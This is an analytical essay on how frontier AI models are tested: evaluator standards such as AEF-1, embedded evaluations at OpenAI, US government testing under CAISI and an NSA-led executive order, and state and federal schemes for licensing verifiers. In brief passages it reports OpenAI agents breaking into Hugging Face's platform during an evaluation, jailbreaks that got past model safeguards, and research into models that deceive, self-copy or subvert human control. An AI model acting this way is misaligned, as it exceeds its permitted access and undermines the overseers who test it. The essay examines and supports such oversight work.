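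That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against requiring an independent party to test the model and publish the result. Governments require large companies to have their accounts audited without specifying which invoices the auditor must check. The lack of standards is also a problem for the voluntary system, because a developer can choose among evaluators whose results nobody can properly compare.

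### The evaluators' own terms

Evaluators have tried to agree on conditions they would all insist on, so that each does not have to negotiate the same points privately. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators separate from the developers' Frontier Model Forum. The network's standard, AEF-1, is titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025.

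AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist. SecureBio, which helped to write it, groups its requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its own analysis, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. The developer may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio adds its own rules, including a commitment to publish corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind.

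The known adopters are all evaluators. In September 2026 the network named Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early users. An evaluator can decide on its own to disclose who paid it, but only the developer can provide a model without safeguards. If the developer refuses, an evaluator that follows the standard can explain the limitation to its readers or turn down the job.

The checklist's wording also leaves gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the question about employment covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Somebody who left the developer last month, or is discussing a job there, could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals often ask about earlier ties as well; PNAS, for example, asks about the previous 48 months. The rule against control by the developer does not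 expressly cover control by its competitors, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding.

Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. That seems too harsh on the document as a whole, because a revision could fix most of these omissions with a few more questions. But he also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of being invited back, a problem no disclosure form can solve.

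The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September about evaluators who work inside a developer, is more demanding and puts more of the obligations on the company. More than 100 people initially signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. They want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and to be able to communicate directly with the company's board. A developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but only for specified reasons and within a time limit. It should also have several evaluators working on different risks, and let them tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

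The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They do not regard embedded evaluators as a substitute for giving independent researchers wider access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more specific design, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims and then report publicly. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to copy itself to another computer, Apollo's staff could look for a case that the monitoring had missed. This method uses the developer's knowledge without relying on its judgement, but the developer still has to make claims precise enough to be disproved.

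### The objection that developers keep control

The most serious complaint about voluntary testing is that the developer decides what outsiders test and what everyone else learns. A developer can pick a subject on which it expects to do well, schedule the testing too late to change much, or commission no tests. Readers of a system card see only the tests the developer chose to include, with no list of the others.

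Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, makes part of this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper says that, until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time, and an untrustworthy model could do damage inside the company. Some risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can judge from the model alone.

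Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models during a cybersecurity evaluation. This happened well before outsiders would normally have tested a final version, so even an excellent test of that version would have come too late. The incident also counts against the argument from inside knowledge, because OpenAI knew far more about its agents than any outsider did and still failed to prevent the break-in.

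Defenders can reply that voluntary arrangements have begun to correct this. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conversations with employees, cooling-off periods and publication, among other things.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.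 Such work would go much deeper than a test of a finished model.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but found that it did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had offered. A voluntary commitment depends on the developer's willingness to keep it, and an evaluator has no regulator to complain to when the developer narrows the terms.

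A tester whose access is restricted can say so publicly if its contract allows. Apollo had made OpenAI agree that it could explain the conditions and limits of its work, and it soon needed to. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps enough to prevent a firm conclusion. The public might never have learned this if the contract had required OpenAI's approval for every publication. Apollo's right to speak gives OpenAI a reason not to restrict access, but it cannot make up for what Apollo might have found with fuller access.

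## The case for testing by government itself

A government tester does not depend on developers for repeat business. In the United States, a federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News pointed out in November 2026 that safety testing is very different for AI models. The government tests them only if the developers agree, and it does not publish most of its findings.

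### What a government can bring

Some of the knowledge needed to judge a dangerous answer is classified. If a model suggests a way to make a nerve agent, an academic chemist can say whether the reactions are plausible. A government specialist may also know which methods real weapons programmes tried and abandoned. Intelligence agencies similarly know which cyberattack techniques hostile states are using and which weaknesses nobody has fixed.

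Microsoft, which develops frontier models itself, made this argument when it announced agreements with the American and British institutes. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the expertise needed to test for national security risks as "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with. A company announcing a partnership is likely to be generous about its partners, and "uniquely" overlooks private specialists such as SecureBio, though it is about right for nuclear weapons and state hacking.

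A legislature also funds the institute, so the institute doesn't lose a fee if it publishes an unflattering report. It can still lose access to unreleased models, because neither the American nor the British institute can compel a developer to hand them over.

The argument I find hardest to match with private testers is about warning.

If a private evaluator finds that a model can break into hospital equipment, it can tell the developer, but a confidentiality agreement may stop it from telling the hospitals. A government can alert the hospitals and the equipment's manufacturer, and press for a fix before the model is released. The James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of regulation, supports this use of government testing. It endorses a proposal, which would need no new law, for developers to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release so that officials can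 identify threats and coordinate a response.

Developers can warn people too. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 150 cyber defenders, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). But Anthropic chose the recipients, and another developer might not have made such a release.

### The agreements with developers

The American arrangements began with the memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. NIST announced that these provided for access to major new models and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The Congressional Research Service later observed that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers.

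In their first joint test, the American and British institutes assessed an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks and got round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The two institutes published a report on what they had tried and how the model compared with others.

On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among the five companies with agreements.

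These agreements let the centre test a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, which SecureBio also asks for.

Specialists from other parts of government may take part in the testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This gives a small office access to expertise it could not employ full-time. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where specialists can ask a model questions they could not ask on an ordinary company server.

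The companies' agreements differ in emphasis. Under its agreement, Microsoft will work with NIST on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. The two will develop shared datasets and procedures so that other testers can repeat the work.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not say how many were public. The public ones include the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Published evaluations are probably a small minority, because developers are unlikely to want the government to describe their unreleased models in public.

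### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how quickly a model could find weaknesses in widely used software. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing.

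The spy agencies did better under the order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA shares the design work with the Treasury and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence.

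| Who | Part under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design the classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Determines what counts as a "covered frontier model" |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Advises on the design |
| Developers | May ask whether a model qualifies, give early access to it and help choose trusted partners |
| Trusted partners | Receive covered models early, to help protect critical infrastructure |
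| Outside evaluators | None specified |

The benchmarks measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that crosses a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not give the threshold, and it is slightly unclear about whether the NSA's director only sets it or also applies it to each model. Most commentators assume the director does both. The director must consult several officials on this decision, but not NIST.

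A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Trump declined to sign it because he did not want to slow American companies down. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions. The shorter period gives testers less time to find problems, but David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, welcomed it because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

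The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval process. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense, still complained about the designation: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right that the order gives developers no way to contest the designation. But the NSA would presumably need the developer's help to run the benchmark on an unreleased model.

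The order reflects the argument about warning. It sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute repairs. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. A test result could therefore lead to repairs and better defences, which would be more useful than just reporting it in a system card.

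### How the government has carried it out

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites sources who said the White House planned to show the details only to participants. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part.

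Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the White House had told developers the programme would not cover open-weight models. In the same article, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but he did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system. "Access" could also mean using a model for the agency's own work rather than testing it.

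The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a good deal to Britain, whose institute also depends on early access. There is still no public evidence of a completed test under the order, but because the benchmarks are classified, there might be none even if a test had been completed.

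CAISI kept its own agreements and its role in unclassified evaluations. In June, however, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

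The pause had at least one exception. The centre's page on the NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. The centre also continues to publish guidance, such as its November draft on measuring uplift. But ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why.

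Private evaluators contribute to the centre's work but have no obvious role in the NSA's. Scale AI developed its chemistry benchmark through its partnership with the centre, and OpenMined is working with the centre on confidential testing. Under the order, the government may share its assessments with researchers "as appropriate", and an evaluator could conceivably become a trusted partner. But trusted partners receive models to improve cyber defences, not to check the NSA's conclusions.

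### The British institute

UK AISI, the obvious comparison, is part of the British government's science and technology department and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. According to ABC News, the American centre gets about one-eighth as much money, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

The British institute's work is also broader. Its agreement with Microsoft covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. The American centre's agreement with Microsoft covers methods for finding security and safety failures.

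The larger difference is in what the public can read. UK AISI regularly publishes results for named American models, including a December 2026 cyber test of two of OpenAI's. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that others can use and criticise its methods. Some of its work has to remain secret, but the British example is good evidence that a government institute can have access to frontier models and still publish useful findings about them.

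### Secrecy and scope

Keeping a benchmark secret guards against overfitting and prevents attackers from using the questions as a list of promising ideas. The American government has also withheld the framework's rules and most of the centre's results, but these reasons for secrecy are much weaker in those cases. Publishing a confidentiality clause, for example, would not make a company better at hacking.

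Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch an error. If a benchmark badly underestimates a model because the testers gave it the wrong tools, the developer might notice, but only if the NSA shares the assessment.

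Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another layer would take time and money, which is awkward when the whole window is 30 days. Because the centres depend on the Defense Department for funding, they would also be more independent of developers than of the government, so the proposal is sensible for catching technical errors but less so for resisting political pressure.

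The argument that government testing helps warn people about weaknesses is also weaker when the government doesn't publish its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration in June to let CAISI publish again and work alongside the NSA. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he recalled that the centre had published security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. A business cannot avoid a weakness that only the government and the developer know about. The government can warn selected defenders privately, but it has to guess correctly who needs the warning.

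The order's scope is also narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone grow a dangerous virus might never count as a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements fill some of that gap, since its remit includes biological and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI's expertise to play a meaningful role in reviews under the order. Starting with cyberattacks was reasonable in June 2026, because officials had just seen that danger.

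The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend, since developers cannot take them back after release. The administration also wants other countries to adopt American open models, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). An official test might help by giving foreign buyers a reason to trust those models. CAISI can examine open-weight models once they are public, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it can only advise people not to use them.

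### A small office without a law behind it

The centre's small size is a practical objection, but there is a fairly simple answer: give it more money. People have worried about its capacity since at least February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported fears that cuts at NIST would damage the institute. The order of June 2026 did little to help because it relies on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources would support work such as the benchmarks.

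Forty evaluations are a respectable number for such a small office, but the specialists it borrows from other agencies have other jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger "CAISI+" in the Commerce Department, with its own high-security computing facilities and specialist staff. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to strengthen the existing centre and give it more money.

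Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the centre's current responsibilities, and questions whether a budget as large as the British institute's would give it the authority to carry them out. Without a statute, an administration can rename the centre, change its mission or stop its reports without asking Congress, and the administration has now done all three.

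### Political exposure

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and pushed him out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Burns's connection with Anthropic might have worried people who wanted an impartial tester, but removing him within days did not make the post look independent either.

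Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would not be able to see either while the centre publishes so little.

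The government has many interests in the companies whose models it tests, as its relations with Anthropic show. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on military uses of its models, and the two have been in court over the designation. CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic continued. Meanwhile, according to officials cited by Defense One, the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

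The NSA is therefore a customer as well as a tester. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool might be reluctant to report that the tool is too dangerous to release, or might want fewer others to have it. There is no evidence that either motive has affected a test. But a financial disclosure form would not reveal such motives, though it would reveal a private evaluator's fee.

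On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported. The government later lifted the restrictions. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order followed a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold. Given the existing dispute, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was meant to protect safety or to punish Anthropic.

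Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, reaches much the same conclusion. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had good reason to after what had happened to Anthropic.

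Supporters of public testing can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that Lutnick used export controls, a power the government would have had even without CAISI. Better testing might have restrained him, since a published threshold and result would have given Anthropic something specific to contest. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

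Those protections would make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons. They would do less to stop officials from ignoring a worrying result, because nobody goes to court over a restriction that the government never imposed. To guard against that, the testers would need the right to publish their results without the White House's permission.

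## The case for private testers licensed by government

Some people want private organisations to test models under state supervision. The state would decide how safe a model has to be, license the testers and act on their findings, without having to employ every specialist itself.

American lawmakers usually call a private tester an independent verification organisation (IVO), but they mean quite different things by the term. In California, an IVO will be a body on an official list, and nobody will have to hire one. A draft federal bill would require every large developer to retain one.

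### The argument for dividing the work

The nonprofit Fathom has spent two years promoting IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments can't keep up with the technology and that nobody should trust companies to grade their own work. It concludes that the company that builds a model, the organisation that tests it and the body that sets the standard should be separate.

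Fathom wants the government to set outcomes rather than methods. Instead of requiring testers to put 600 chemistry questions to every model, for example, a rule might require that a model give a novice no substantial help in making a nerve agent. The IVO would then choose between written questions, supervised trials and attempts to break the safeguards. IVOs could change their tests as models changed, which answers much of the developers' worry that a law would lock in immature methods. This works only if the government can describe the outcome precisely enough for two honest testers to agree on whether a model meets it.

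Fathom also expects IVOs to compete. An IVO that found a better way to bring out a model's abilities could win work from the others, while a government laboratory has no rivals. Developers could still choose between testers, but only those whose skill and independence the state had checked.

Fathom would make testing compulsory where a model might help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, escape human control, or speed up its own improvement, because it thinks the stakes are too high to let developers opt out. For ordinary injuries and property damage, such as a flood caused by a chatbot's plumbing advice, it prefers a voluntary scheme that rewards developers with a selling point, a clearer legal position and easier access to insurance. It concedes that competition suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many.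 The argument from competition is therefore weakest for the most dangerous models, which most need good testers.

Scale AI proposed a looser version in May 2026. Government agencies would name the risks they wanted examined and interpret the results. Private evaluators would build and run the tests and report to the government. Developers would hand over models before release under formal agreements and receive findings they could act on. For example, if officials were worried about attacks on the power grid, agencies that understand such attacks would define the dangerous ability, a company like Scale would test for it, and officials could warn grid operators before the model was released.

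Scale's proposal would reverse an important term of its 2025 scheme, which let developers decide whether the government saw their results. But it isn't licensing, because Scale says the government could start at once without new laws or agencies. Officials would choose testers as they choose other contractors, Scale would be an obvious candidate, and a developer could still refuse access. Because Chinese developers won't hand over their models before release, Scale wants evaluators to be ready to assess those models within days of release. A law requiring developers to hire a tester would be hard to apply to those companies.

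The big American developers have accepted parts of the idea. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of the state's IVO bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes proposals that Anthropic published in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed a test by a qualified third party. Anthropic also asked the government to explore licensing evaluators and to arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on one developer.

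OpenAI's proposals from about the same time were weaker. According to Fathom, they would let developers hire their own auditors, have CAISI decide how audits are done but not what result a model must achieve, and give the government only an advisory role. The two companies agree that outsiders should check their models, but disagree on whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

### Four legal designs

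On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws, SB 813 on IVOs (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) and a companion law, AB 1405, on registering auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois had already enacted SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The most detailed licensing scheme, in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), is still a discussion draft in Congress.

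| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, section 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tester? | The Government Operations Agency designates it | The same agency registers it | No state body | The director of CAISI licenses it |
| Who chooses and pays it? | Whoever wants the assessment; pay can't depend on the result | The client, at a reasonable rate | The developer | The developer |
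| What does it examine? | The risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Compliance, and whether the developer's handling of catastrophic risk is adequate |
| Who sees the report? | Not specified | The audited company | Two state offices; the public gets a redacted copy and a summary | CAISI and any state attorney general who opts in; the public gets combined findings |
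| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing automatic | Suggested remedies | Recommendations; fines for breaking the act | Corrective actions, follow-up reports and possible referral to the Attorney General |
| What protection from liability does it give? | An audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle a case | None | None in the audit rules; private people can't sue under the act | None in the licensing and audit rules |

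California's SB 813 gives the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants will have to describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the agency must consider their technical staff, their conflicts of interest and their freedom from control by the companies they assess. An IVO must report once a year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to tell the state what it found about any model.

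The law states that nobody has to engage an IVO to develop or operate an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary. The state will in effect publish a list of testers it considers competent and hope that developers, insurers and customers use it.

AB 1405 comes closer to a licence, though for a narrower job. From January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. But a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SecureBio probably wouldn't have to register to keep testing whether an unreleased model helps people grow viruses,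 because it would be examining the model rather than the company's compliance.

The independence rules in AB 1405 are stricter on some points than AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. An auditor may not check its own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law dropped that rule, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit ends.

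Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits it requires begin a year later. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Auditors must know the technical side of frontier safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but they do not need state approval.

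An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has done what the act requires, which includes publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor should catch a developer that promised to test every model for dangerous chemistry and skipped one. But a developer that tested every model might still comply even if it set its threshold for danger much too high, and the auditor has no clear duty to test the models.

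Illinois gives the public the most information. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it would be trivial.

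Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft would both require audits and license the auditors. Illinois will require audits without licensing the auditors, and California will approve IVOs without requiring anyone to hire them. Accounts of the federal draft differ on who would issue the licences, but its text requires anyone who wants to act as an IVO to get a licence from "the Director", defined as the director of CAISI.

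An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would check that developers fixed any problems. Large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the act's passage, and every six months after that. They would have to give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Developers could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

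Besides checking compliance, the IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft defines the risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but had a one in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. That result would horrify many people. The draft doesn't require such a crude calculation, but it gives testers no other way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

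It is stronger on what happens after an audit. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because users had discovered a new ability in the model, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer's response would be due within another seven days, along with the IVO's signed opinion on whether that response was good enough. CAISI could refer the matter to the Attorney General. But the audit rules don't require the IVO's approval before a release, so a developer could release a new model between reviews.

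The draft would also address some of the complaints about CAISI's weakness by putting the centre into law and authorising $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, for three years. However, the section establishing the centre would expire three years after enactment. The first audits might not happen until the second year, so IVOs would have to build businesses that depend on a regulator that might soon be abolished.

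One clause looks like a serious drafting mistake. When a company gives CAISI information under the centre's listed duties, the clause bars any government from using it to regulate the activity concerned. Those duties include receiving audit reports and referring problems for enforcement. Read literally, the draft may let CAISI pass on a bad report and then forbid anybody to act on it. The drafters presumably wanted to protect only information that companies volunteer, but they would need to state that limit.

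### Other proposals, and the European rule

Trahan also has her own bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Transformer* reported in December 2026 that the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. For Fathom, that is a large gap, because an IVO is supposed to measure a model against an outcome that the government has set.

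In June Anthropic wanted the government to explore a licensing system, but the bill it later circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would not require evaluators to have a licence. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill without licensing would be quicker to put into practice, since there are few evaluators and a licensing office would take time to set up, but it would give the company being tested more say over who is qualified to test it.

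Two other states are trying the idea cautiously. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) summarises a Virginia bill that would have the state's information technology agency license IVOs, though Fathom says the measure Virginia enacted in April directs a study. Connecticut followed in May with a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts verify whether products meet them.

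The EU requires outside evaluation without licensing the evaluators. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anybody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator and reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question the choice but keeps no list of approved evaluators. Signing is voluntary, although the underlying duty to evaluate such models is in the EU's AI Act. The exception for a failed search is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might qualify for it simply by offering terms too poor to attract evaluators.

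### What a licence would vouch for

A licence may give a weak test more authority than it deserves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If the science can't yet support a certificate of safety, the state could license an honest and skilled tester whose results still provide very little evidence of safety. A hospital choosing an AI system might then rely on those results because the tester was licensed, and ask fewer questions.

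California tries to prevent this with disclaimers. The agency must state on its website that its criteria for IVOs aren't an endorsement of any AI system, and the auditors' registry must carry a similar notice about the auditors. But AB 1405 also requires auditors to show their registration number clearly on all advertising, and most customers will see the number and never visit the website.

Requiring testers to disclose what they couldn't establish would help more. AB 1405 requires auditors to list anything within the scope of the audit that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their access. The federal draft has similar rules. If an IVO had tested a model only with its safeguards on, its report would have to explain how much that left unknown. But the report goes to the audited company under AB 1405 and to CAISI under the federal draft, so a customer could see that the tester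 had a licence but might never learn about the gaps.

In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups called today's AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards and too few resources for complex audits. The committee instead concluded from the letter that audit requirements had kept failing because there was no framework for deciding who could do the audits. Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that the California laws were "the first step" towards a system with more required or expected audits.

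The state could license a tester for one kind of work, as accreditation bodies do with laboratories, so licensing could start in some areas before others. The first licences might cover testing for cyberattacks, because it is fairly clear whether a model has broken into a practice network. It might be years before anyone could get a licence to judge whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

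### Who would get the first licences

Fathom sponsored SB 813, which in California means it promoted the bill and worked with its author. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an early version, describes Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO" (multistakeholder regulatory organisation, the bill's earlier name for an IVO). Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified. A group of opponents doubted whether anyone in the country could meet the requirements "other than perhaps the sponsor".

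That version would have given a new MRO a lot of freedom. The Attorney General would have had to designate at least one MRO, could not have changed an applicant's plan, and would have relied on the MRO to audit its own independence. An organisation could have helped write the law, won the first designation and then certified its clients under a plan it had written itself.

An interested party can still be right, and the legislature removed most of these features. As signed, SB 813 requires the agency to publish its criteria, develop procedures for suspending an IVO, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Universities and nonprofits can apply as well as companies, and the agency does not have to designate anyone. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate accepted the final version by 39 votes to none, after passing an earlier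 one by 31 to 7. Fathom's and Scale's proposals should be read carefully because both are interested parties, but Fathom's interest is a poor reason to reject a law that no longer favours it.

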